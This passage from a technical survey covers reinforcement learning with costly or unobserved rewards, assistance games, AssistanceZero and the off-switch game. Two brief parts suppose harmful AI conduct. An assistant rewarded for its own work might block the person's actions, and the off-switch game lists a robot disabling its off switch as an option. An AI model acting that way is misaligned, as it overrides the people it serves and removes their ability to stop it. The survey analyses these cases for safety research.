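Krueger and colleagues point out that no index can solve the problem either, because the choice between two arms can depend on the value of a third. Their own rule, the mind-changing cost heuristic, estimates how many questions m̂ it would take for the second-best arm to catch up with the best. The agent pays if

$$c\,\hat m<\alpha\cdot\text{(expected regret of committing now)}$$

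where α is a tuning parameter. The rule compares the price of a whole series of questions with what the agent might gain from it. In bandit tests with query costs of 2 and 50, it never quite beat the best alternative, but it held up better than the others when the cost changed.

Paying for evidence also changes how fast regret grows. Telling apart two arms whose mean rewards differ by Δ takes about 1/Δ² observations. In an ordinary bandit, each trial of the worse arm loses Δ, so learning loses about 1/Δ in total. When the agent has to pay for observations, each one costs c however close the arms are, so the total is about c/Δ². An agent that can't tell the arms apart loses up to nΔ over n steps. Regret is worst when these two losses are about equal, so it grows as n^(1/2) in the ordinary problem and n^(2/3) when the agent pays. Over a million steps, ignoring constants, regret is 1,000 in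 the ordinary problem and 10,000 with payment.

### Only rewards that bear on a choice

In an MDP with several states, the agent also has to decide in which states to ask about the reward. Schulze and Evans illustrate this with two small problems in which the agent knows where every action leads but not what reward it gives. In Late Fork, the agent walks down a corridor with one available action at each step until the end, where it chooses between two. In Early Fork, it makes its only choice at the start, and each option leads down a different corridor.

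In Late Fork, every policy collects the same corridor rewards, so they don't affect which policy is best, and the agent should pay to see rewards only at the fork. In Early Fork, the rewards along each corridor determine which first action is better, so every one of them may be worth buying. An agent that tried to learn the reward function as accurately as possible would treat the two problems alike and waste money on the corridor rewards in Late Fork.

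This argument holds only if the rewards are independent under the prior. If the corridor's reward were correlated with one of the rewards at the fork, seeing it could help the agent choose. The agent also has to know the dynamics to recognise that a state is unavoidable. It can learn them without asking about rewards, so it may do best to explore the layout first and ask later.

Krueger and colleagues tested several rules on a long corridor with a fork at the end. The rules that estimated the value of information separately for each state did better, because they didn't ask about the corridor. On a ten-state chain with a reward only at the far end, the better rules used simulations to choose a single number of questions to ask about each state. When each question carried a penalty of 10, never asking did remarkably well on the chain, probably because the task was hard and the prior was optimistic.

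### BAMCP++

BAMCP, the tree search described earlier, would solve the BAMDP with null observations if it had unlimited simulations. With a realistic number, it hardly ever asks to see the reward. Schulze and Evans trace this to its rollouts, the simple behaviour that completes each simulation beyond the search tree. The rollouts use a Q-learner trained only on rewards the agent has actually seen. The Q-learner can't learn until the agent asks, but the agent won't ask until its simulations show a benefit. They show none because the rollouts don't use what the agent learns by asking in a simulation. Even if one arm has given a reward all ten times it was pulled in a simulation, the rollout is just as likely to pull the other.

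BAMCP++ changes BAMCP in two ways. The Q-learner keeps learning within each simulation from the rewards that simulated questions reveal, so later simulated steps can exploit them. The search also averages several rollouts at a new node before deciding which actions to examine further, because a single noisy rollout can cause it to rule out paying to learn the reward too early.

One test of BAMCP and BAMCP++ used a two-armed bandit whose arms pay out with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, with a query cost of 0.5. With more than 15 pulls, the return of BAMCP++ was close to that of an agent that knows the better arm, minus the cost of three queries. BAMCP did little better than choosing at random. With 12 pulls, a Bayes-optimal agent would still query, but BAMCP++ often didn't, because querying then increases the return only if the agent makes no mistakes afterwards, and most simulations contain some.

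BAMCP shows the same weakness in problems without a query cost. It did well earlier on two joined loops of four steps each, where all rewards were visible. When Schulze and Evans lengthened the loops to up to ten steps and gave BAMCP 10,000 simulations per decision, its performance fell to that of a simple Q-learner.

They then compared BAMCP++ with two Q-learners that had rules for when to ask for the reward. First-N asks the first N times it takes each action, and the other uses a version of the mind-changing cost heuristic. The table shows average returns with a query cost of 0.5. For the forks, it uses the larger of the two sizes they tested, where the highest possible total reward equals the number of episodes.

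| Task | BAMCP++ | First-N | Mind-changing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random MDPs | 60.2 | 55.7 | 48.5 |
| Late Fork, 30 episodes | 27.4 | 25.6 | 25.7 |
| Early Fork, 30 episodes | 23.8 | 23.7 | 22.8 |
| Late Fork, 50 episodes | 43.5 | 45.2 | 42.1 |
| Early Fork, 50 episodes | 32.9 | 42.9 | 39.3 |

BAMCP++ performed best on the random MDPs, which have five states and three actions, and it asked no more often than First-N. It had an advantage there because its prior was the distribution that had generated the problems. It kept the same prior on the forks, where that prior no longer fitted. It also ran 200,000 simulations per decision on every task, even though the last task is 250 steps long and has a far larger search tree. First-N asks indiscriminately, which matters less when there are more episodes in which to use the answers. It also benefited because every reward was 0 or 1, so one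 value of N suited every action. If some rewards were much noisier than others, the agent would need to ask about the noisier ones many more times.

### When paying may not reveal anything

In active reinforcement learning, the agent can always see the reward if it pays. In practice, the reward is often unavailable. For example, an owner who has gone out can't report it, and a sensor may work only in some rooms. Monitored MDPs, which Parisi and others introduced in 2024, describe these cases by adding a second process, the monitor, with its own states, actions and costs. The monitor shows the agent either the true reward or the symbol ⊥, which means the reward is hidden. What it shows can depend on chance and on the agent's earlier actions, such as switching on a camera. Hidden rewards still count toward the agent's return.

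In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) call a problem solvable if the agent can observe every reward under some circumstances. For unsolvable problems, they seek the policy that is best if every reward the agent can never observe has its lowest possible value. Suppose one door leads to a snake, another to gold, and a third to either a snake or a more valuable treasure, but the agent can never see what it gets from the third. Under this policy, the agent takes the gold. A Bayes-optimal agent would value the third door at its prior mean, so it would choose that door if it thought the treasure likely enough.

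Their algorithm extends MBIE-EB, one of the bonus methods in the Chain comparison. It adds bonuses to rewards it has seen and assumes the worst about those it hasn't. Pessimism alone would stop it from ever finding rewards that are merely hard to see, so it devotes some episodes to looking for them. After n failed attempts to see a reward, it treats the chance of seeing it as at most

$$1-e^{-\beta/n}$$

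With β = 3, this limit is 0.26 after ten failures and 0.03 after a hundred, so the incentive to keep looking fades.

Kazemipour and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the algorithm is within ε of the pessimistic optimum on all but about

$$\frac{|S||A|H}{\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^5\rho}$$

steps, leaving out constants and logarithms. H is the maximum episode length, and ρ is the smallest nonzero probability of seeing a reward. If the monitor works one time in twenty, the bound is twenty times as large as with a perfect monitor. They also show that the dependence on 1/ρ is essentially unavoidable.

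The algorithm beat the previous best method, Directed-E², on 43 of 48 benchmarks and matched it on the other five. In a separate grid test, the agent could never see the rewards of some cells. The new algorithm learned to avoid these cells, while Directed-E² kept visiting them. But those cells had the worst possible reward, −10, so the pessimistic assumption happened to be correct. Directed-E² also started from random guesses about rewards, and the researchers note that it would also converge in such problems if it started from pessimistic ones.

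### Asking what to do

People often find it easier to say what they want done than to put a number on it. Doshi-Velez, Pineau and Roy (2012), in *Reinforcement learning with limited reinforcement*, therefore let the agent ask an expert for the best action in its current situation, at a cost ξ. The agent never sees a reward. For each candidate model θ, let Q_θ(s, a) be the value of taking action a and then acting optimally with θ known. The expected loss from a is

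$$L(a)=\sum_\theta b(\theta)\Big[\max_{a'}Q_\theta(s,a')-Q_\theta(s,a)\Big]$$

The agent finds the action with the smallest expected loss, takes it if that loss is below ξ, and otherwise asks and follows the advice. (In their full model the physical state is hidden too, so each θ comes with its own belief about it.)

The old papers matter to the owner with probability 0.1. If the robot has to decide tonight, throwing them out has an expected loss of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, and keeping them has an expected loss of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. A perfect answer from the owner would reduce the expected loss from 0.5 to 0, so the robot asks when the penalty for asking is less than 0.5.

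The rule is less reliable when the agent can put off the decision, because Q_θ has the same flaw as the averaged values in Dearden and colleagues' planner, which made the robot wait instead of testing. With γ = 0.95 and a penalty of 0.1 per question, waiting one more evening has an expected loss of only 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, so the robot waits every evening and gets no reward, although asking at once would be worth 0.8. This is consistent with the guarantee that Doshi-Velez and colleagues prove, because an agent that stays within ξ of the best action at each step can still lose up to ξ/(1 − γ) in total, which is 2 here.

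The expert's answers are also evidence about the reward. If the expert recommends an action, the agent shifts its belief towards models in which that action is best. In the experiments, the agent assumed that the expert is wrong 30% of the time. Under that assumption, the answer "keep the papers" would raise the probability that they matter from 0.1 to only 0.21. Keeping them would still be the better choice, because throwing them out is better only when the probability is below 1/6.

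Doshi-Velez and colleagues also prove that the agent asks only finitely many questions. It asks only when its models disagree, and each answer rules out at least one of them. The proof doesn't apply when answers might be wrong, because such answers only make some models less likely.

The experiments covered six standard problems with between 2 and 26 states. Agents that could ask performed fairly steadily from the start and generally asked less as they learned. Agents that couldn't ask did worse on most problems, but they had no evidence about the reward, so the comparison doesn't show whether this rule chooses its questions well. The "expert" was a computed near-optimal policy instead of a person. Inferring rewards was the hardest part of the computation, and it was becoming intractable on larger problems.

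### When an unseen reward can be learned at all

All these methods assume that some observation carries information about the reward, even if the agent must give up a lot of reward to get it. Vanessa Kosoy, in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, works out what this assumption requires. In her example of an unlearnable problem, two hidden states are worth 0 and 1, and two buttons move the agent between them. The agent doesn't know which button leads to which state, and every observation is blank. With γ = 0.9 and a starting state worth 1/2, an agent that knew where each button led would earn 9.5, while one that doesn't know can expect 5 whatever it does.

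Replacing the unseen reward with its expected value, 1/2 at every step, would leave each policy's expected return unchanged. But the informed agent would then also earn 5, so the ignorant agent would appear to have no regret.

Kosoy's solution attaches rewards to what the agent could observe instead of to the labels of hidden states. She defines a state by the probabilities of the agent's possible future observations under every policy. Two states that no policy could tell apart therefore count as one and must have the same reward. She also requires that small changes in these probabilities change the reward only slightly, and that a random mixture of two states have the average of their rewards.

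She proves that rewards of this kind are exactly those the agent can measure by experiment. For each such reward function, some procedure always ends and gives an unbiased estimate of the reward of the state where it began. A single run may be far off, but the average over many runs approaches the true reward.

Observing an outcome to learn its reward may destroy the outcome. Kosoy describes an agent that works levers to shape scrap metal inside a closed box. Opening a shutter lets the agent see the metal but also makes the machinery thrash about and ruin the shape. The agent has to keep the shutter closed most of the time to produce anything of value, but open it occasionally to learn which lever movements work. Active reinforcement learning, where each query has a fixed cost, is a special case of this problem.

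She then proves a regret bound for problems in which the agent sees the state but doesn't know its reward. For example, a robot sorting balls by weight can tell gold from silver by sight without knowing which is heavier. The bound assumes that there are no traps and experiments have a limited expected length. As γ approaches 1, the average loss per step shrinks at least as fast as (1 − γ)^(1/3), up to a logarithmic factor, compared with (1 − γ)^(1/2) in her bound for visible rewards. An agent with discount factor γ looks ahead about n = 1/(1 − γ) steps, so the two bounds correspond to total losses of n^(2/3) and n^(1/2), the same rates as for bandits with and without a query cost.

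The bound applies to an algorithm that combines posterior sampling with a reward experiment between episodes. Posterior sampling alone would never run these experiments, so the algorithm schedules them in advance.

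## Inferring the reward from a person's actions

People's actions show what they want, even when nobody asks them. An owner who plans to serve dinner in the garden will probably carry chairs outside, and a robot that sees this can start laying the garden table. To learn from such evidence, the robot needs a human model, which gives the probability of each human action under each possible reward.

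### The assistance game

In an assistance game, a person and a robot share one reward function, which only the person knows. Fern and colleagues' hidden-goal MDP, described earlier, was an early version. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues gave the general definition in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). The game has states s, actions a^H for the person and a^R for the robot, transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R), a reward R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) with parameter θ, a discount factor, and a prior over the starting state and θ.

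Chance draws θ from the prior, and only the person sees it. At each step both players see the state, choose their actions, earn the same reward and see what the other did. The robot has to choose from the history of states and actions, because it doesn't observe the reward. A pair of policies is worth

$$J(\pi^H,\pi^R)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\Big]$$

The game's other name, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, refers to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from a person's behaviour. IRL usually assumes that the person acts optimally, or nearly so, as if no robot were there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot shouldn't adopt the reward function it infers as its own. If its owner wants coffee every morning, the robot should bring the owner coffee, not want coffee itself. The game avoids this problem by giving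 the robot the same reward that the person receives.

They also object that efficient behaviour can be poor teaching. Someone who makes coffee quickly doesn't show the robot where the spare beans are or what happens if the pot stays on the heat too long. In an assistance game, the person has a reason to show these things and the robot has a reason to ask about them, because both get more reward when the robot is better informed.

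### Planning for both players

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if a designer could choose both the person's and the robot's policies before the person learns θ, finding the best pair would be equivalent to solving a POMDP. In this POMDP, a coordinator sees every state and action but not θ. At each step, the coordinator chooses the robot's action and gives the person a rule for what to do under each θ. The hidden state is the pair (s, θ), so the POMDP has |S| × |Θ| states.

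The owner's rule for choosing actions determines what the robot can learn. If the owner carries chairs to where they want to eat, the robot can infer their plan from seeing one chair moved, but it learns nothing if the owner would carry the chair outside whatever they wanted.

Some optimal pair of policies therefore depends on the past only through the current state and the robot's belief. The person knows both policies and has seen the same history, so they can work out this belief and tell what the robot still needs to learn. This problem is much easier than general cooperative problems, where each player keeps accumulating private observations, because the only private fact here is θ, which never changes.

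The difficulty is the number of rules. If the person has two actions and there are 20 possible goals, the coordinator has 2²⁰ rules to choose from at every step, or just over a million. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by using the fact that the person knows θ. Fix a plan for the robot, consisting of a first action and a further plan for each thing the person might do and each next state. The plan's α-vector is then

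$$\alpha(s,\theta)=\max_{a^H}\Big[R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a^H,a^R)\,\alpha_{a^H,s'}(s',\theta)\Big]$$

Once the robot's plan is fixed, what the person does under one goal θ doesn't affect the value under another. The planner can therefore find the person's best action for each goal separately, comparing 40 numbers instead of a million rules. The same method works for a person who makes mistakes, if the planner averages over their likely actions instead of taking the maximum. But the number of possible robot plans still grows very fast with the horizon.

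### Fixing a model of the person

A designer who can't choose the person's policy can assume one. If the human model π_H(a^H | s, θ) is fixed, the person becomes part of the robot's environment, and the robot faces a single-agent problem that Rohin Shah and others (2020) call an assistance POMDP. Its solution is the robot's best response to that particular way of acting. After each human action, the robot updates its belief by

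$$b'(\theta)\;\propto\;\pi_H(a^H\mid s,\theta)\;b(\theta)$$

A common choice is the noisily rational, or Boltzmann, model:

$$\pi_H(a\mid s,\theta)=\frac{e^{\beta Q_\theta(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q_\theta(s,a')}}$$

Q_θ(s, a) is the value to the person of taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards, usually calculated as if they were acting alone. The parameter β sets how reliably they choose better actions. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows, the probability that they choose the best action approaches 1.

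Suppose the owner will serve dinner either in the garden or in the dining room, and carrying a chair to the right place is worth 2 more to them than carrying it to the wrong one. With β = 1, they carry it to the right place with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88. A robot that starts with a belief of 1/2 and sees one chair go outside therefore gives the garden a probability of 0.88. Seeing a second chair go outside raises this to 0.98. With β = 0.1, the first chair would raise the probability only to 0.55.

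Multiplying all the rewards by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten, so a value of β is meaningful only once the designer has fixed the scale of the rewards. The model also treats the owner's choice for each chair as a separate decision. If the owner put the second chair outside only because the first one was there, the robot counts the same evidence twice.

An assistance POMDP fits the earlier description of a BAMDP with an unknown, unseen reward. Treat the person's latest action as part of what the robot can see. Each θ then defines an MDP in which

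$$P_\theta(s',a^H\mid s,a^R)=\pi_H(a^H\mid s,\theta)\,T(s'\mid s,a^H,a^R)$$

The robot knows the physical dynamics T, so all its evidence about θ comes from the person. The hyperstate again consists of the visible state and the belief, and the same Bellman equation applies.

How a robot interprets a shut bedroom door doesn't affect how likely the door is to be shut, but a person may act differently once they notice that the robot is learning from them. The robot's belief update then uses the wrong probabilities, even if its model of the person was accurate when they were alone.

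### Whether to ask or act

In an assistance POMDP, asking a question is one of the robot's actions and answering it is one of the person's. Suppose the owner is equally likely to want the table laid in the garden or the dining room, and the reward is 10 for laying the right table and −5 for laying the wrong one. Laying either table without asking has an expected reward of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. If asking reduces the reward by 1 and the owner always answers correctly, asking first has an expected reward of 10 − 1 = 9.

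If the robot gives the likelier place a probability of b, acting at once is worth

$$10b-5(1-b)=15b-5$$

The expected value of laying the table without asking exceeds 9, the value of asking first, when b is above 14/15, so a robot that is 94% sure should act without asking. A question is worth less if the owner sometimes answers wrongly. If the owner answered correctly nine times in ten, asking once at even odds would be worth 7.5, and a second question wouldn't improve the robot's choice enough to justify asking it.

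Suppose the robot now has an afternoon and an evening, with time for one job in each. The owner is on the phone all afternoon and can't answer a question until the evening. Washing the glasses is worth 2 wherever dinner takes place. During the call, the owner carries two chairs to one place or the other, in full view of the robot.

| Plan | Expected total reward |
|---|---|
| Guess and lay a table, then wash the glasses | 4.50 |
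| Wait, ask in the evening, then lay the right table | 9.00 |
| Wash the glasses, ask, then lay the right table | 11.00 |
| Wash the glasses and watch the chairs, then ask only if they went to different places | 11.58 |

Washing the glasses is useful under both goals, so the robot can do it while it waits for evidence. With β = 1, both chairs go to the same place 79% of the time. When they do, the robot is 98% sure and lays that table without asking, which is worth 9.73. If the chairs go to different places, its belief returns to 1/2 and it asks.

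### Why not learn the reward first?

Many systems learn a reward function in one stage and optimise it in the next. Shah and others argue that a single policy for both is better. They treat the two-stage method as an assistance game in which the robot can't do useful work in the first stage or learn anything in the second. A robot without these restrictions could still follow any two-stage plan, so its best plan is at least as good, provided that both methods use the same prior and human model and can compute their best plans.

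The assistant's plans can depend on answers it doesn't yet have. In Shah's example, a robot has to bake a pie but doesn't yet know which filling Alice wants. It makes the crust while she is at the office, asks her when she gets home and then adds the filling. A two-stage learner can't make this plan, because the part of the system that bakes can't ask questions.

Alternating between the stages doesn't solve the problem, because a separate planner that expects no further evidence maximises the mean reward, as shown earlier. In the dinner example, it values laying a table in the afternoon the same as laying one in the evening, because it doesn't account for the answer that will arrive in between.

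Like the agents that are penalized for observing rewards, an assistant asks only about what could affect its choices, so it won't ask what colour the owner would like the house painted unless it might have to paint it. It can also help with a task it is still learning about. If someone starts to collect baking ingredients, it can fetch the mixing bowl. An assistant using standard IRL would watch a complete demonstration first and help only the next time.

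An optimal assistant has these advantages, but finding its policy requires solving a POMDP. When that is impractical, a two-stage method that works may be better than a poor approximate solution to the assistance game.

Simple rules do well in some cases. Fern and colleagues studied an assistant that offers to do the person's next action. The person ignores a wrong offer and carries on without loss. Suppose each goal determines the next action, and the assistant always offers the action with the highest probability summed over goals. Whenever the offer is wrong, the action the person takes had a probability of at most 1/2, so Bayes' rule at least doubles the probability of the true goal. With 16 equally likely goals, the assistant can therefore make at most four wrong offers. This argument fails if a wrong action does damage, as laying the wrong table does.

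Another response is to avoid inferring a reward at all. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) describes an assistant that maximises the influence of the person's actions on what happens next, called empowerment. The method doesn't need a list of goals, and it worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. But the assistant has no estimate of how much the person values each outcome, so it can't work out whether a question is worth asking.

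### When the person adapts to the robot

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a person benefits from teaching a robot the reward. The person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot sees this and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

A person who ignored the robot would make two paperclips whenever θ is above 1/2. The robot would conclude that θ averages 3/4 and make 90 paperclips. If θ is 0.52, the person's two paperclips are worth 1.04 and the robot's 90 are worth 46.80, for a total of 47.84. If the person makes one of each instead, they give up 0.04, but the robot infers that they value the two about equally and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51.

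The person does better by making one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. Optimal behaviour for someone working alone is therefore not optimal in the game, even when the robot expects that behaviour. The expected total rises only from 69 to 69.27, but a person with θ near 1/2 gains about 5.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show that a robot with the wrong idea of why the person acts can leave them unable to get what they want. A person and a robot take turns building one of two block shapes, which can be called A and B. At one point, a person building A alone would have to put the next block at the side, while a person building B could put it at the side or on top. If the robot assumes that the person acts as if alone, then a block at the side changes its probability for A from b to

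$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

even if the person never makes mistakes. If b was 0.25, the new probability is 0.40, and the robot completes B. If the person puts the block on top, the robot also completes B. Someone who wants A can therefore do nothing to get it.

In their remedy, the robot first imagines a person who acts alone and a robot that learns from that person. It then imagines a second person who chooses actions with that simple robot in mind, and interprets the real person's action as if this second person had taken it. If that second person wanted B, they would put the block on top, because that rules out A, so a block at the side now means A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies in a class of games where a single action can identify the goal.

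The remedy depends on the person signalling in this way. Suppose A has a probability of 0.25 and the person instead acts as if alone. Someone who wants B then puts the block at the side half the time, so the more sophisticated robot builds the wrong shape 37.5% of the time, compared with 25% for the simple robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that their robot at least responds more to what the person does, so the person has more control over the result. That is an advantage if people discover how to use it.

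### AssistanceZero

Early experiments on assistance games used small worlds with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a much larger world based on Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks. Only the person sees the target house. The two work in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each empty or holding one of nine types of block. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals and over 20,000 possible actions, though most actions are invalid at any moment.

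Let d(s, θ) be the number of blocks the players would still have to place or break to finish house θ. The shared reward for a step is

$$d(s,\theta)-d(s',\theta)$$

so a correct block earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1. (Laidlaw and colleagues print this with the sign reversed, but describe it correctly.) Some jobs, such as digging out the foundation, require little knowledge of the goal, while decorating the house requires a lot.

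They first trained an assistant to work with a fixed human model that imitates recorded players. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that doesn't use a model of the environment. PPO easily learned to build houses when it could see the goal, but it failed as an assistant. Because the reward is shared, much of it depends on what the simulated person does, and even a sensible guess about the house sometimes loses a point. Early in training, the clearest pattern was that placing and breaking blocks tended to be a mistake, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing.

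Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, which helped slightly. They warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by stopping the person from placing blocks and placing them itself.

AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, the algorithm that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with tree search. A recurrent network reads the history and produces four outputs:

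1. a probability for each action the assistant might take,
2. an estimate of the future reward,
3. a probability for each type of block in each cell of the target house, and
4. a probability for each action the person might take next.

The tree search uses the last two outputs to simulate what the person will do and how much reward each action will bring. Training then moves the network's action probabilities closer to the search results, and its predictions closer to the actual houses, human actions and rewards. The third output serves as the assistant's belief about θ. As in VariBAD, this belief is a learned approximation to the one Bayes' rule would give.

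The table shows averages over 1,000 houses that weren't in the training set.

| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best PPO variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero reduced the simulated person's work by about a fifth while completing more of the house. Switching off the tree search after training made no difference, so the search matters here for training the network. The assistant could not ask questions, so the experiment tests how well an assistant can learn from a person's actions, but not whether it can choose between asking and acting.

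Modeling the human was a separate problem, for which Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions by five people and compared eight models. In half of the sessions, the person had an expert human assistant. The prediction error in the table is the cross-entropy on people building alone, so lower is better.

| Human model | Prediction error | House completed after 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
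| Maximises reward (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 97% |
| Imitates recorded players | 1.89 | 17% |
| Imitates and plans ahead | 1.98 | 44% |
| Real people | – | 42% |

The model that only maximised reward built far faster than real people and predicted their actions badly. The imitator predicted single actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it built too slowly. Adding tree search to the imitator made it do well on both prediction and speed, and seemed to produce the best assistants. The best imitators used the history as well as the current state and θ, which may help them represent people with different levels of skill.

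Laidlaw and colleagues tested AssistanceZero, the assistant trained with this model, on real people. After a practice round, each participant built the same house alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human, and with an assistant trained to imitate the expert, in random order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the expert's at 4.0 and the imitation assistant's at 1.7. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. After someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it broke the others.

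This is good evidence that an assistant trained on simulated people can help real ones. The comparison with imitation is weaker evidence, because the imitation assistant learned its role from only about nine recorded sessions. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't compare AssistanceZero with a full version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method for training language models to give answers that people rate highly. They suggest that assistance games could replace RLHF, with one language model playing a user who has a hidden task and another judging whether the assistant completed it. An assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask clarifying questions, but they haven't tested the idea.

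### People with unknown biases

A noisily rational person makes random mistakes, but real people also have biases that lead to systematic ones. If the robot knows a person's bias, it can include that bias in its model of the person. Otherwise, it has to infer both the bias and the reward from the same behaviour.

Behaviour alone can't separate a person's reward from their biases. In a discussion on the podcast AXRP (2020), Daniel Filan and Rohin Shah agree that someone who pursues one reward function perfectly is indistinguishable from someone who does exactly the wrong thing under the opposite one. The Boltzmann formula shows why, since changing the signs of both β and Q leaves every probability the same. The robot therefore needs a prior that makes some biases less likely than others.

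In *Zero-shot assistance in sequential decision problems*, De Peuter and Kaski give an assistant a joint belief over a person's reward and biases. The assistant offers advice, and the person makes the decisions. The person may reject good advice because of a bias, so the assistant has to work out what a rejection means. It plans with a form of Monte Carlo tree search that accounts for how its beliefs about the biases will change.

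Suppose the robot suggests the garden and the owner says no. If the robot assumes the owner is unbiased, it becomes certain that dinner is in the dining room. Now suppose it gives a probability of 0.3 that the owner rejects every first suggestion. The probability of a rejection is then 1 if the owner wants the dining room and 0.3 if they want the garden. If the robot initially thought the two rooms equally likely, its belief in the dining room rises to 1/1.3, or 0.77. This is below 14/15, so it should ask a direct question before laying the table. The rejection also raises the probability that the owner is biased from 0.3 to 0.46, so on another day the robot should learn less from a rejection of its first suggestion.

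### People who are still learning what they like

Assistance games normally assume that the person knows θ. Lawrence Chan and others (2019) dropped this assumption in the assistive multi-armed bandit. The person doesn't know how rewarding each arm is, but sees the reward after every pull and learns from it. The robot chooses which arm to pull. It sees which arm the person would choose, but never the reward.

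Chan's later review, *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, explains that the problem is difficult only because the person is still learning the arms' average rewards. If the person already knew them and almost always suggested the best arm, the robot could pull the arm the person had suggested most often, and its total regret would stay finite.

The robot now has to consider what the person has experienced as well as what is true. Suppose the robot knows that the person has tried each of two dishes five times, but not how many of those meals they liked. That number could be anything from zero to five for each dish, so there are 36 combinations that might explain the person's next request.

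Chan and others found that people who do better alone don't always do better with a robot's help. Suppose a robot's owner enjoys one dish 80% of the times they eat it and another 40%. A careful owner tries each dish ten times, then always asks for the one they enjoyed more often. Choosing alone, they settle on the better dish 97% of the time and end up enjoying 79% of their dinners. A careless owner, who asks for the same dish again after a good dinner and switches after a bad one, enjoys only 70%.

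But a robot that knows the careless owner's habit can infer from their requests whether each dinner was good. It can keep count, ignore individual requests and eventually serve the better dish almost every evening, which brings the owner close to 80%. It can't do the same for the careful owner, who may settle on the wrong dish and keep asking for it, giving the robot no further information. A good human policy for an assistance game therefore has to communicate what the person is learning as well as use it.

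### Guarantees for repeated assistance

All these methods need a prior over rewards, and most also need a model of the person. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* what the two players can guarantee without either. In each of T rounds, the person sees their current preference θ_t and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The preference can change every round, but the sequence is fixed before play begins. There is no physical state, and the assistant sees the reward after each round.

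They measure success by assistance regret, the difference between what the players earned and what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned:

$$\alpha\max_{\pi_H,\pi_A}\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(\pi_H,\pi_A;\theta_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t$$

Here π_H is what the person does for each preference, π_A is how the assistant responds to each action, and r_t is the reward they received. The factor α, which is at most 1, lowers the standard they have to meet.

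A lower standard is necessary because finding the best pair is hard. With ten preferences and five actions for each player, there are 5¹⁵ pairs, or about 30 billion. Once the assistant has a response for each human action, the person can pick the action whose response works best with it for the current preference. Each new response gives the person another option, but it adds less when they already have good ones. This property, called submodularity, allows efficient algorithms to reach a fraction 1 − 1/e of the optimum, or about 63%. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction with regret that grows more slowly than T, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

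The algorithms' regret over T rounds, measured against that 63%, grows like T^(3/4), or like T^(1/2) if the players share a way of translating sequences of human actions into assistant policies before they start. Over a million rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms, the average regret per round is 0.03 in the first case and 0.001 in the second. The T^(1/2) rate is essentially the best possible.

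The person changes their policy rarely so that the assistant has time to learn what their actions mean, and the assistant has to adapt quickly after each change. Without the shared translation, the assistant can use any learning algorithm that follows these changes well enough.

The guarantee is still weak in practice. If the best pair would average 0.9 per round, the players are guaranteed only about 0.57 in the long run. The person also has to follow the prescribed algorithm, which few owners would do. The result doesn't extend to preferences that depend on earlier rounds, for which Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove basic limits on what the players can learn.

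## Deferring to a person who knows the reward better

Instead of asking its owner a question and then deciding for itself, a robot can leave the decision to the owner by announcing what it is about to do and letting the owner stop it. If the owner knows the reward better than the robot does, this can be the robot's best action because, like asking a question, it uses the owner's knowledge to improve the choice.

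### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced the problem to a single choice. A robot has a plan worth U to a person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot can carry out the plan at once, disabling its off switch if necessary; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the plan and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

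A person who makes no mistakes allows the plan when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0). A robot that decides alone gets the larger of E[U] and 0. Waiting is never worse:

$$\mathbb E[\max(U,0)]\;\ge\;\max(\mathbb E[U],\,0)$$

This holds because max(U, 0) is never below U or 0. It is another case of the rule that free information can't lower the expected return. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

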